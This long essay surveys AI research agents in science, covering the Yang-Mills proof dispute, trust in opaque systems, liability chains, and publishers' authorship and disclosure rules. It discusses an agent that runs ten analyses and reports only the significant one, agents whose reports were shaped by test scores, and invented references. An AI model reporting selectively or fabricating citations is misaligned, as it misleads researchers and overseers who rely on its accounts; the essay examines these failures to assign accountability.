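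The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem. It published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. Its members accepted the result because of the computer check, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

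In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that the theorem Lean checked establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem does not accept unless the solver also proves further properties. Edward Witten, who helped write that description and belongs to the advisory group, had called the proof a "very important milestone." Woit objected that OpenAI had overstated what the theorem proved, which no kernel can detect. He did not claim that Lean had made a mistake.

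The committee released the written proof in late November, after what it called "a good deal of controversy about this decision." It defended the delay as a chance to check an important claim carefully before distributing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that the secrecy had protected OpenAI's claims from challenge for a month. Woit has the better argument, because OpenAI had already publicised the result. A journal's referees also work in private, but they can reject a paper before the public hears of its result.

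### For and against releasing the proofs

The best reason to publish the manuscripts is that mathematicians can use a correct proof whoever produced it. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on a result its model found in May. Keeping the October results private would have left people working on problems the model had already solved. The advisory group had also asked for prompt release. Publication exposed the sign error within a day. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

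Critics object more to how OpenAI produced and published the results than to the results. The company chose when to release hundreds of papers and left outside mathematicians to work out which were right. Outsiders cannot rerun the model, so Sutherland advises them to treat the claim about single prompts as unverified. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes a September letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians had already warned that rushed announcements leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They also argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster could damage the field.

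OpenAI changed its approach for some of the results it announced on 26 October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that outside groups would explain the computer science and physics results, get credit for doing so, and make sure earlier researchers were credited too. This puts experts in charge of attribution, but the advisory group had said AI companies should search the literature themselves before a release.

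On balance, publishing the formalised results was better than withholding them. The case for publishing the unformalised ones is weaker, because OpenAI was already planning to formalise more and could have released them in smaller batches as it finished the Lean proofs.

### Why other fields are harder

An agent's work is easiest to check in mathematics, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. A reader does not need the original instrument, sample or participants, or a record of the agent's failed attempts. She can check the proof years later and get the same answer.

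A computer could verify the statistics in the study of the plant compound, but it could not detect that the compound's colour had spoiled the readings. A person or a robot would have to grow the bacteria again and measure them another way. If an agent published 700 such studies, other laboratories would have to repeat the experiment in each one.

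## Whether a system that cannot be blamed can be trusted, and who answers for it

Outside mathematics, results rarely come with complete evidence, so scientists have to believe people whose work they have not checked. They can blame those people for cheating or carelessness, but it makes no sense to blame an AI research agent. Philosophers disagree about whether this prevents scientists from trusting an agent's results, and the law is unclear about who answers for its mistakes.

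### The argument from trust

John Hardwig, the philosopher who discussed the physics paper with 99 authors, asked in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) what justifies a physicist in using a colleague's measurement. She has not seen most of the evidence for it and might not understand it if she did. But she may have reason to think that her colleague is competent, worked carefully, is telling the truth and knows the limits of his ability. Much of this concerns his character, and Hardwig concluded that the trustworthiness of researchers is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge."

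Koskinen accepts this view and argues that it leaves science without an adequate account of its dependence on AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers divide their work, so they have to accept results they cannot check.
2. Accepting a colleague's result in this way takes trust as well as reliance, because the colleague could deceive them or cut corners.
3. Only someone who can take responsibility for her actions is a suitable person to trust.
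4. When scientists use an instrument they do not understand, they trust the people who designed and built it.
5. Nobody, including the developers, can fully understand how some AI systems reach their results.
6. Scientists who use such a system therefore depend on something they cannot trust, and nobody behind it can take full responsibility for how it works.

Scientists need to trust their colleagues' judgement as well as their honesty. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt points out that this judgement includes how they balance false alarms against missed effects. An AI system that sorts tissue samples into healthy and cancerous also strikes this balance, but there may be nobody who can explain how it treats a doubtful sample.

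Koskinen takes her idea of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process essentially opaque if human limitations prevent anyone from knowing everything that matters to the result. A microscope is not opaque in this sense, because a biologist who doesn't know how hers works could learn or ask someone who knows. A large neural network, with billions of adjustable numbers, is essentially opaque even to its developers. In 2018 Tom Brown and his colleagues designed a small, colourful sticker that made image classifiers identify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. They believed the classifiers were picking out the most striking item in the picture, but Koskinen notes that the reason is still not entirely clear.

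Her argument does not cover every use of AI. If an agent only suggests a hypothesis, and people then test it with methods they understand, the agent's opacity does no harm. Opacity becomes a problem when the agent's judgement is part of the evidence, as when it decides which wells to discard from the bacterium study.

An agent is usually less opaque than an image classifier, because it does much of its analysis by writing programs that a statistician can read. If it tries ten analyses and reports the best, all ten may be in the execution log. The reason the agent chose that one is harder to find. The model will explain its choice if asked, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the choice.

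### Whether a good record is enough

Scientists rely on thermometers and telescopes without being able to blame them. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply the same reasoning to computer simulations that nobody can follow in detail, arguing that scientists may rely on a simulation if it consistently produces reliable results. Evidence of this can come from checking the software, comparing its output with observations, varying the assumptions, reviewing the record of earlier successes and failures, and asking experts.

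Koskinen agrees that this describes how many scientists work, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Her objection matters less if the only question is whether to act on a result, since that depends on how often the system is right.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that Koskinen asks too much of AI. Conclusions from observation can always be wrong, even when people do all the work, so scientists already trust results without certainty. Requiring full transparency from an AI system would hold it to an unusually high standard. Peters is right about certainty, but a human colleague who might be wrong can still answer questions and face consequences, and Koskinen worries that with an AI system no one can.

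*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. This system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Nobody can follow its calculations in detail, but biologists have good evidence that it is accurate. In 2020 the organisers of the CASP competition gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not published. Many of AlphaFold2's predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so biologists know which parts to treat with caution.

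Such a record would be much harder to build for an AI research agent. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 of its results are wrong, a tester would have to check about 300 results, chosen at random, and find no errors, because an agent that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). AlphaFold2's developers could compare its predictions with many thousands of known structures, but for an agent that studies bacteria, someone might have to repeat 300 experiments. The record would also be weak evidence about the agent's work on a different subject, and might no longer apply once the developer had replaced the underlying model.

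### Trusting the people around the system

People who cross a bridge trust the engineers, not the bridge. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg makes a similar point about scientific instruments: scientists who rely on them are trusting the people whose careful work produced them. Perhaps scientists can trust an agent's developers in the same way, but Koskinen doubts it, because the developers do not fully understand the system either.

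This seems too demanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. A manufacturer could answer for the purity of the tablets, and a doctor for the dose, without knowing the mechanism. Similarly, a developer could take responsibility for testing an agent thoroughly and reporting its failures honestly, and a researcher could take responsibility for using it only where the tests apply. Neither would need to follow every calculation in the neural network.

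Trusting people in this way is the best reply to Koskinen, but it works only if someone has accepted these duties. Nobody had accepted them in the example of the drug company that lost a year's work to an agent's error.

Some philosophers go further and treat a scientist and her tools as a single agent, with the scientist answering for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if she can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen replies that a scientist would probably notice a classifier labelling a seagull as a toaster, but not a subtler mistake. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, since people do not monitor their own memories either. But historians still look for independent evidence before they accept a recollection as proof, and scientists could reasonably ask the same of an agent's results.

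### The dispute over the word "scientist"

One of the best-known research agents is called The AI Scientist. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) object to the name because, they say, it treats a machine as a person.

Resnik and colleagues distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child caused the damage, but a parent who should have been watching may be responsible. To be morally responsible, someone must have caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and been a moral agent. In their view, a moral agent understands her duties and has an inner motivation to fulfil them. They find too little evidence that current AI systems have what moral agency requires, such as consciousness, a personal history or feelings like guilt.

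Resnik and colleagues describe science as a community of people who share values such as honesty and rigour and agree to live by them. They argue that AI research agents cannot make that commitment and so cannot be trustworthy members of the community. They accept that some philosophers set a lower standard for moral agency and that future systems might meet even the higher one. But they say people should treat the systems according to what they are now, just as an eight-year-old is not allowed to vote even though she will one day be an adult.

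Their conclusion does not depend on disputed claims about consciousness and motivation. A researcher who keeps honest records only because she fears dismissal is still accountable, since she has a job and a reputation to lose. An agent has neither, and although its developer can retrain or withdraw it, that is more like repairing a machine than punishing a person. Resnik and colleagues similarly point out that a mechanic repairs or replaces a car's fuel pump instead of blaming it. Even Levy, who denies that scientific authorship requires responsibility, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers.

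The best argument for calling some of these systems scientists is that the word describes what they do. King defines an AI Scientist as an intelligent agent that observes the world through experiments and forms models to predict and explain what it observes. He needs a term that distinguishes it from an assistant that searches the literature, from AlphaFold2, which makes predictions but doesn't choose questions, and from a robotic laboratory that only optimises a recipe. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also defines "AI scientist" by the work the system can do with little human supervision.

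The name of a job has been applied to machines before. At Greenwich in the nineteenth century, a computer was a boy who did arithmetic. The word later passed to machines that did the same work, and no one now takes it to imply a wage or an employer.

But Airy answered for the Greenwich observatory's figures, not the boys who computed them. The word "computer" described a task and implied little standing, whereas "scientist" implies standing as well, so a reader who sees it may assume that someone answers for the result. King says that humans remain superior in moral responsibility. His use of "scientist" for an AI system does little harm in a technical survey that defines its terms, but Resnik and colleagues are right to object to it in a company's publicity or on the title page of a paper.

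### One error and six parties

When an agent reports only the best of ten analyses, responsibility for the error can spread along a chain of people and organisations. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher gives an agent hospital records and asks whether a common blood-pressure drug slows memory loss. The drug has no such effect. The agent analyses the records in ten ways, finds one significant result by chance, and writes a paper that mentions only that analysis. The head of the laboratory approves the paper and a journal publishes it. A start-up then spends a year trying to develop the drug, and a doctor prescribes it to a patient who faints and breaks her hip.

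| Party | What they knew | What they could have done | Which rules may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI model | Models sometimes report results selectively | Train and test the model to report every analysis | Contracts and product liability |
| Maker of the agent | The software tries several analyses and keeps the best | Make every paper state how many analyses the agent tried | Contracts and product liability |
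| University | Its staff use agents | Train staff and require them to keep logs | Duty to investigate misconduct; grant fraud law; employer liability |
| Head of the laboratory | An agent wrote the draft | Ask how many analyses it had tried | Misconduct law if reckless; authorship rules |
| Researcher who used the agent | The topic, the data and the finished paper | Fix the analysis in advance and read the log | Misconduct law if reckless; authorship rules |
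| Journal | The paper and anything the authors disclosed | Ask for the log and code | Editorial guidelines on correction and retraction |

The model's developer may have known that the model tended to report selectively, but it did not know about this study. It could have trained the model to report every result, though an agent's maker can add instructions and software that undo that training. US misconduct law would probably not apply to the developer, because it did not propose, conduct or report the research. Its contract with the agent's maker is likely to include a warning that the model makes mistakes and a limit on what the maker can claim from the developer.

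The agent's maker had much better information, because it had designed the software to try several analyses and decided how the software would choose between them. Printing the number of analyses in every paper would have taken almost no effort and would have warned everyone who handled the paper afterwards. Yet few rules require the maker to do this. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, an exemption that may cover an agent sold only to laboratories.

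A university must investigate misconduct, and it can also face claims under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle claims that a researcher's falsified data had helped win federal grants. The act covers anyone who knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. It would probably not cover a university that used the drug study in good faith to support a grant application.

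The head of the laboratory could have prevented the error by asking how many analyses the agent had tried. But if she was used to supervising people, who would probably have mentioned nine failures in a meeting, she may have had no reason to ask.

The researcher was closest to the work and signed the paper. Pennock argues in *AI and Responsible Authorship* that a scientific author's role is less to write a paper than to authorise it as a fair representation of the evidence. The researcher authorised this one after seeing the results of one of ten analyses. If the agent's maker gave her the log, she could have found the other nine.

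The journal knew the least, and readers who lost money by relying on the drug paper would find it hard to sue it. In 1991 a US appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check the book's accuracy, even though two people had needed liver transplants after using it to decide which mushrooms to eat. The journal can still correct or retract the paper.

Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, proposes that liability should follow control, which researchers, institutions and AI companies hold to different degrees in AI-assisted research. She also argues that those who benefit from exclusive rights in a paper should generally be liable for misconduct in it, and that an AI company might sometimes qualify as a co-author and share that liability. In the drug study, the agent's maker controlled how the software selected a result, while the laboratory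 controlled whether to publish it. Her principle would make both answerable, but misconduct law applies mainly to the laboratory.

### When failing to check becomes reckless

Under US misconduct law, leaving out the nine failed analyses could count as falsification, but someone can be guilty of it only if they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The agent that left out the analyses is not a person, and the researcher and the head of the laboratory did not know the analyses existed. A university could conclude that the paper misrepresents the research but that nobody committed misconduct. The authors would still have to correct the paper.

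Much depends on what the researcher knew:

| What the researcher did | How misconduct law probably applies |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to keep trying until it found a significant effect, and hid this from readers | She acted intentionally |
| Saw the ten analyses in the log and submitted the paper anyway | She acted knowingly |
| Ignored a colleague's warning that the agent hides failed analyses | She was reckless |
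| Knew that AI systems make mistakes, and read the paper but not the log | Unclear; she may only have been careless |
| Relied on the maker's assurance that the agent runs one planned analysis, and checked some of its logs | She made an honest error |

Many real users are probably in the position of the researcher who read the paper but not the log. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) apply this to references invented by an AI system. They argue that such references might count as fabricated data if they directly support the findings, as they do in a review article, and the researcher did not check that they exist.

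This standard is reasonable for references, which anyone can look up in a minute. It is less useful for the best-of-ten error. A researcher could check every reference in the agent's paper and recalculate the statistics without learning that nine other analyses had failed, because the evidence was in the log.

She would have been reckless under the US definition only if she was indifferent to a known risk. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes may not be enough, because many mistakes have nothing to do with falsification. Luo and colleagues showed in 2025 that test scores influenced what two research agents chose to report, but a specialist in memory loss may never have read a paper about machine learning agents. A university could remove some of this doubt by warning its staff in writing, since anyone who ignored the warning would find it harder to say she did not know the risk.

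If most laboratories never read their agents' logs, she could also argue that she had not departed from accepted practice.

Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precedent for charging a scientist with misconduct that an AI research agent performed. They say institutions would need clear guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use. Without it, two universities could reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct.

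### Who pays for the damage

The start-up and the injured patient probably care more about compensation than punishment. One view is that existing law is adequate, because courts already hold employers liable for their staff and companies for their products.

An employer is normally liable if an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of her work. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee, though, so the patient would have to show that a person at the university was careless. If the researcher took reasonable care, the university is not liable for her actions, but it might still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it bought an agent that it knew was unreliable.

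Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not treat information as a product, so the patient would have to show a defect in the agent, not in the paper. She would also have to trace her fall back to the agent through a researcher, a journal and a doctor who decided to prescribe the drug.

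The start-up has a weaker claim. The directive covers injury, damage to some kinds of property and some losses of data, but not money wasted on a bad idea. US courts also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and this exemption may apply to some research agents.

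Existing law therefore works better for some injuries than for the most common harm from a false result, which is wasted time. The same is true when human scientists publish false results. The drug company Amgen reported in 2012 that its scientists could confirm only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. Companies already expect many published findings to fail, and they pay to find out which ones. Agents could raise that cost by producing more papers.

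Tracing responsibility could become harder as agents start delegating work to one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect research tasks to pass between people and agents at different institutions, and propose infrastructure to track accountability and liability. Good records would help a court apply the law, but would not by themselves make a financial loss recoverable.

Resnik and colleagues also consider whether the law might come to treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations. They expect companies that sell or use agents to try to avoid liability, which could create pressure for this change. The change might be worse for a victim than having nobody to sue. A corporation usually has property that a court can order it to hand over, but an agent might have none. The victim could then win her case and receive nothing, while the company that made the agent kept the profits.

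### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine can usually predict what it will do, so it is fair to hold them responsible. If a machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker may be unable to predict or control what it does. Matthias argued that blaming the maker would then be unjust, and that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

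Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, also list responsibility gaps among the risks of AI agents. According to The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, they warn that heavy reliance on AI may leave no clear human responsible when errors or invented information cause harm, particularly in medicine.

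An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that the word "autonomous" makes this problem look more mysterious than it is. Kantian philosophers use the word for someone who acts on moral principles she has considered and endorsed, which no current AI system can do. Attributing a failure to the system's autonomy therefore draws attention away from the people who trained it, gave it permissions and chose to use it. The article still describes an "accountability vacuum", in which AI systems can act with serious consequences but the means of assigning responsibility have not kept up.

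The best-of-ten error fits this account better than it fits Matthias's. Anyone who designs software to keep the best of ten results can predict that it will sometimes keep one that succeeded by luck, even though nobody could have predicted which of the ten analyses that would be. The agent's maker could have prevented the error, and the researcher could have asked how the software worked, so both can reasonably be asked to defend their choices.

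Some errors would leave nobody to blame. An agent might misread an abbreviation that only one hospital uses, even though its maker tested it thoroughly and the researcher checked a sample of its work. Errors can be blameless without AI too, as with the mislabelled bottle, and someone could still have a duty to explain and correct them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci drew a similar distinction in 2021 between gaps in culpability and gaps in accountability. A university can close an accountability gap by giving someone the job of answering questions about an agent's work, even if no one deserves punishment.

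Resnik and colleagues say that when an agent does something that would be misconduct in a person, it would be morally indefensible for no one to be responsible, so the humans who use the agent must take responsibility. This is a good reason to give users that duty before they start, but it does not show that a user who had no such duty, and could not have known about the error, was at fault.

A person can also have a duty that she cannot realistically fulfill. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how this happens in software companies, where agents write code, automated tests check parts of it and people approve the result. As agents produce more code, reviewers have less time to understand each change, but they keep approving the changes. Adding automated checks makes this worse, because people rely on them instead of examining the code.

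A laboratory could easily end up in the same position. If its agent writes 20 papers a month and each log takes six hours to read, reading every log would take one person 120 hours, about three quarters of her working month. She might read the first few carefully and skim the rest, though her name would still be on every paper.

Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, warn of a related problem, the diffusion of responsibility. In the drug study, the researcher might assume that the maker had prevented selective reporting, the laboratory head might assume that the researcher had read the log, and the journal might assume that both authors had checked the analysis. Each assumption is understandable, but together they would leave the work unchecked.

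### Blaming the nearest person

If six parties contributed to an error and misconduct law mainly applies to two of them, those two are likely to get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in a 2019 article. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

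One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude, and they put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered it. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them obscured how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

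The law can concentrate blame in the same way. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, the only person they charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

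A postdoctoral researcher who supervises an agent could be in a similar position. She did not design the software, and the head of the laboratory may have set the number of papers she has to produce. She is on a temporary contract and has less power than anyone else in the chain to change how it works. Resnik and colleagues advise scientists to treat an agent like a graduate student, to expect mistakes and to give it critical feedback at each stage. That is sensible advice for someone with the time to follow it and the authority to stop the project.

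How much blame she deserves depends on how much she could have found out. If the log was on her computer and she never opened it, she should have to explain why. If the software's maker withheld the log, she could not have found the nine failed analyses however carefully she worked, and punishing her would not stop the software from making the same error in another laboratory.

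## What publishers require, and proposals for making someone answerable

Publishers hold the people who sign a paper responsible for everything in it, including anything an AI system produced. This gives readers someone to complain to. But journals and conferences mostly punish the mistakes that are easiest to see, such as references to papers that do not exist.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

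ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some researchers soon listed it as a co-author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) ruled this out in a position statement the following February. COPE (2023) argues that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, and that they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright because they are not legal entities. The American Mathematical Society reprints the statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

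ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* gives much the same reason. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* states that AI tools do not meet the accountability requirements of authorship. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, also bars AI authors. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for all of it, however they produced it.

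These rules date from when AI mostly helped with writing, but they also cover other uses. COPE explicitly includes tools that collect and analyse data. If an agent runs a whole study, the paper must still name people as its authors and describe the agent as a tool.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a team that used a system of coding agents to automate parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. People then checked and edited the manuscript and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it for a talk. The human authors say they remain responsible for the manuscript's methods and claims.

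### What authors have to disclose

Most publishers allow authors to use AI if they say so. Journals and conferences differ in how much detail they want, as a comparison of ICMJE and COPE with Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* and the policies of ICLR and NeurIPS shows:

| Body | What authors must disclose | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | How they used AI, in the cover letter and the paper | Corrective action; hiding AI use may count as misconduct |
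| COPE | Which tool they used and how, in the methods section | They are liable for any breach of publication ethics |
| arXiv | Any significant use of generative AI | A one-year ban if they clearly did not check the output |
| Royal Society journals | Which parts of the work AI generated, in a published statement | Editors and reviewers judge whether the use was appropriate |
| ICLR 2027 | Which listed tasks they used AI for, and which they did not | Possible rejection without review for a serious falsehood |
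| NeurIPS 2026 | Important, original or unusual uses, but not routine ones such as checking grammar | They remain responsible for all content, including references |

Rules can also differ within one conference. NeurIPS requires people to write the text of its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. They may use AI on the text only for copy-editing and similar changes, but they may still use it in the research.

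These duties depend on authors being honest. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask authors whether they used AI and warns that authors may not admit it.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output. Authors lose access to arXiv for a year, and after that a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. He reasoned that if authors did not check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." According to 404 Media, his examples included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

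Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a slightly milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which only some authors will need peer review after the year is over, typically for just three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program and through complaints from readers.

arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, which is strict but gives each of them a reason to read the paper. It makes an exception for collaborations of thousands. If one member posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv expects the collaboration to identify that person and impose the main penalty.

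According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. arXiv's simpler rule that each author can post only two new papers a month may be easier to enforce, and a researcher whose agent writes 20 could not post them all.

Dietterich's reasoning is sound, because an invented reference is good evidence that nobody read the reference list. But the rule would not catch the blood-pressure drug paper, in which an agent reported one analysis out of ten, because its references could all be correct.

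### How many authors disclose their use of AI

In the first two years of the disclosure rules, few scientists seem to have followed them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. In January 2025 about 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these required disclosure. By October almost 800 more journals required it.

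He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in papers' abstracts, since language models use some words more often than people do. Estimated use rose at about the same rate in journals with and without an AI policy. The method works for large groups of papers but cannot show whether a particular author used AI.

They also searched 164,579 full papers for disclosures. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, 76 disclosed using AI to help with the writing, or about one in a thousand. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when He and Bu estimate there was one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. Two thirds of the disclosures were in journals with a policy. About 70% of journals had one, so this is roughly the share we would expect if the policies made no difference, though journals vary in size.

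The study does not show that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule. Some journals had no policy, and others may have introduced theirs after the papers appeared. The method He and Bu used could not distinguish light polishing, which some journals do not ask authors to declare, from text that AI had written. They looked for disclosures mainly in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter.

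People disagree about why authors don't disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that many are being cautious, because the rules are unclear and reviewers might think less of their work. But in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville compares hiding AI use to hiding a conflict of interest, and calls it a lie. That is fair if the journal clearly asked about AI use, but many authors may never have noticed the policy.

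Mathematicians were more open in 2026. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new arXiv paper in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, over five days in September. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, reports what he found:

| Statement about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| Used AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| Used AI only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
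| Did not use AI | 6 | 3.9% |

More than a third of these papers therefore reported using AI for the mathematics itself. De Bie thinks the real share is higher. When a paper has no statement, readers cannot tell whether its authors used no AI or ignored arXiv's rule, so he wants authors to include a statement even if they did not use AI.

He wrote to every paper's authors, 152 papers in all, and had received 33 replies when he published his count. Several authors promised to add a statement, while others refused to name the model they had used. Springer has told the editors of one journal that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026, which should at least make missing statements less common.

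A requirement can still fail if nobody enforces it. SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, had a disclosure rule. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who helped choose its papers, writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the conference received about 50% more submissions than expected, and that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI. One of these received good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance.

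The researchers behind another submission admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether a paper written entirely by AI could get past the referees, and planned to train their system on the referees' comments. The paper had human authors, as publishers require, but none of them could have answered a question about it. Kretschmer says authors who broke the disclosure rule rarely faced discipline, and argues for mandatory statements with much more detail.

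### References to papers that do not exist

In January 2026 the company GPTZero reported invented references in papers at NeurIPS 2025. Its software searched the web and academic databases for each cited work, and an employee checked every reference it flagged. Some of the invented references had made-up titles, and one listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. Others resembled real papers but had extra authors or a changed title.

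Counts of the NeurIPS papers with invented references vary slightly. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives at least 100 such references in 51 of the 4,841 papers that GPTZero analysed. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, gives at least 53 papers. Both counts are about 1% of the papers analysed. Each paper had passed at least three reviewers, whom NeurIPS had told to flag invented references. GPTZero sells this kind of check, so it has an interest in finding problems, but anyone can verify its findings by looking up the references.

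The NeurIPS board replied that the affected papers were not necessarily invalid. It suggested that some authors had given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) mocks this reply in its full title and raises the question of whether a conference should reject such papers, retract them or let authors correct them.

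Other conferences have been stricter. ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found references to non-existent work in over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026. It rejected all of those papers, whether a person or an AI system had invented the references. ICLR hired GPTZero to check submissions during review. ICLR (2025) had also announced that it would reject papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it.

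The NeurIPS board was right that an invented reference does not make an experiment wrong. But authors promise to check what they submit, and even in the board's example of an innocent mistake, nobody compared the finished reference with the paper it was meant to cite. ACL's penalty is a reasonable punishment for breaking that promise. It is less useful for finding unreliable results, and will become even less useful as agents learn to look up their own references.

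### A conference that required AI authors

Since journals do not accept AI authors, researchers have had little reason to say exactly how much of a study AI did. But for Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and allowed people to be co-authors.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the Agents4Science conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed them all, and human experts also assessed the 79 that scored highest. The organisers accepted 48. Submitting authors estimated how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing.

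| AI's share of the work | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| At least half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve more human work, but the evidence is thin. Seven accepted papers were almost entirely AI-driven, compared with about 11 if the proportion had matched that of all submissions, and chance could easily account for the difference. Submitting authors also estimated the human and AI shares of the work themselves, and they had a reason to give AI plenty of credit because the conference was for AI-led research. Only about one in six accepted papers used a specialised research agent, while most relied on general-purpose models.

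People contributed more to the hypothesis and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This may suit the strengths of current systems, since several authors complained that the models lacked creativity. But it also made people less involved in the stages where an agent chooses which results to report.

The organisers' software flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions. That is far above the 1% at NeurIPS, although the two checks differed and NeurIPS had already rejected most of its submissions. The AI reviewers disagreed about quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and flawless, while a human reviewer suspected that it included only the positive results.

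Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar stage-by-stage checklist. It would give readers much more information than a sentence saying that the authors used AI. But a checklist for the drug study could truthfully record that AI did 95% of the analysis without revealing that it ran ten analyses.

### Whether authors have to be human

Agents4Science listed AI systems as first authors on its papers without any obvious harm. The Leiden Declaration argues for human authorship. Defenders of that position can argue that readers need an author who will answer questions, correct mistakes and lose something if she was dishonest. Opponents reply that reserving authorship for people is a political choice.

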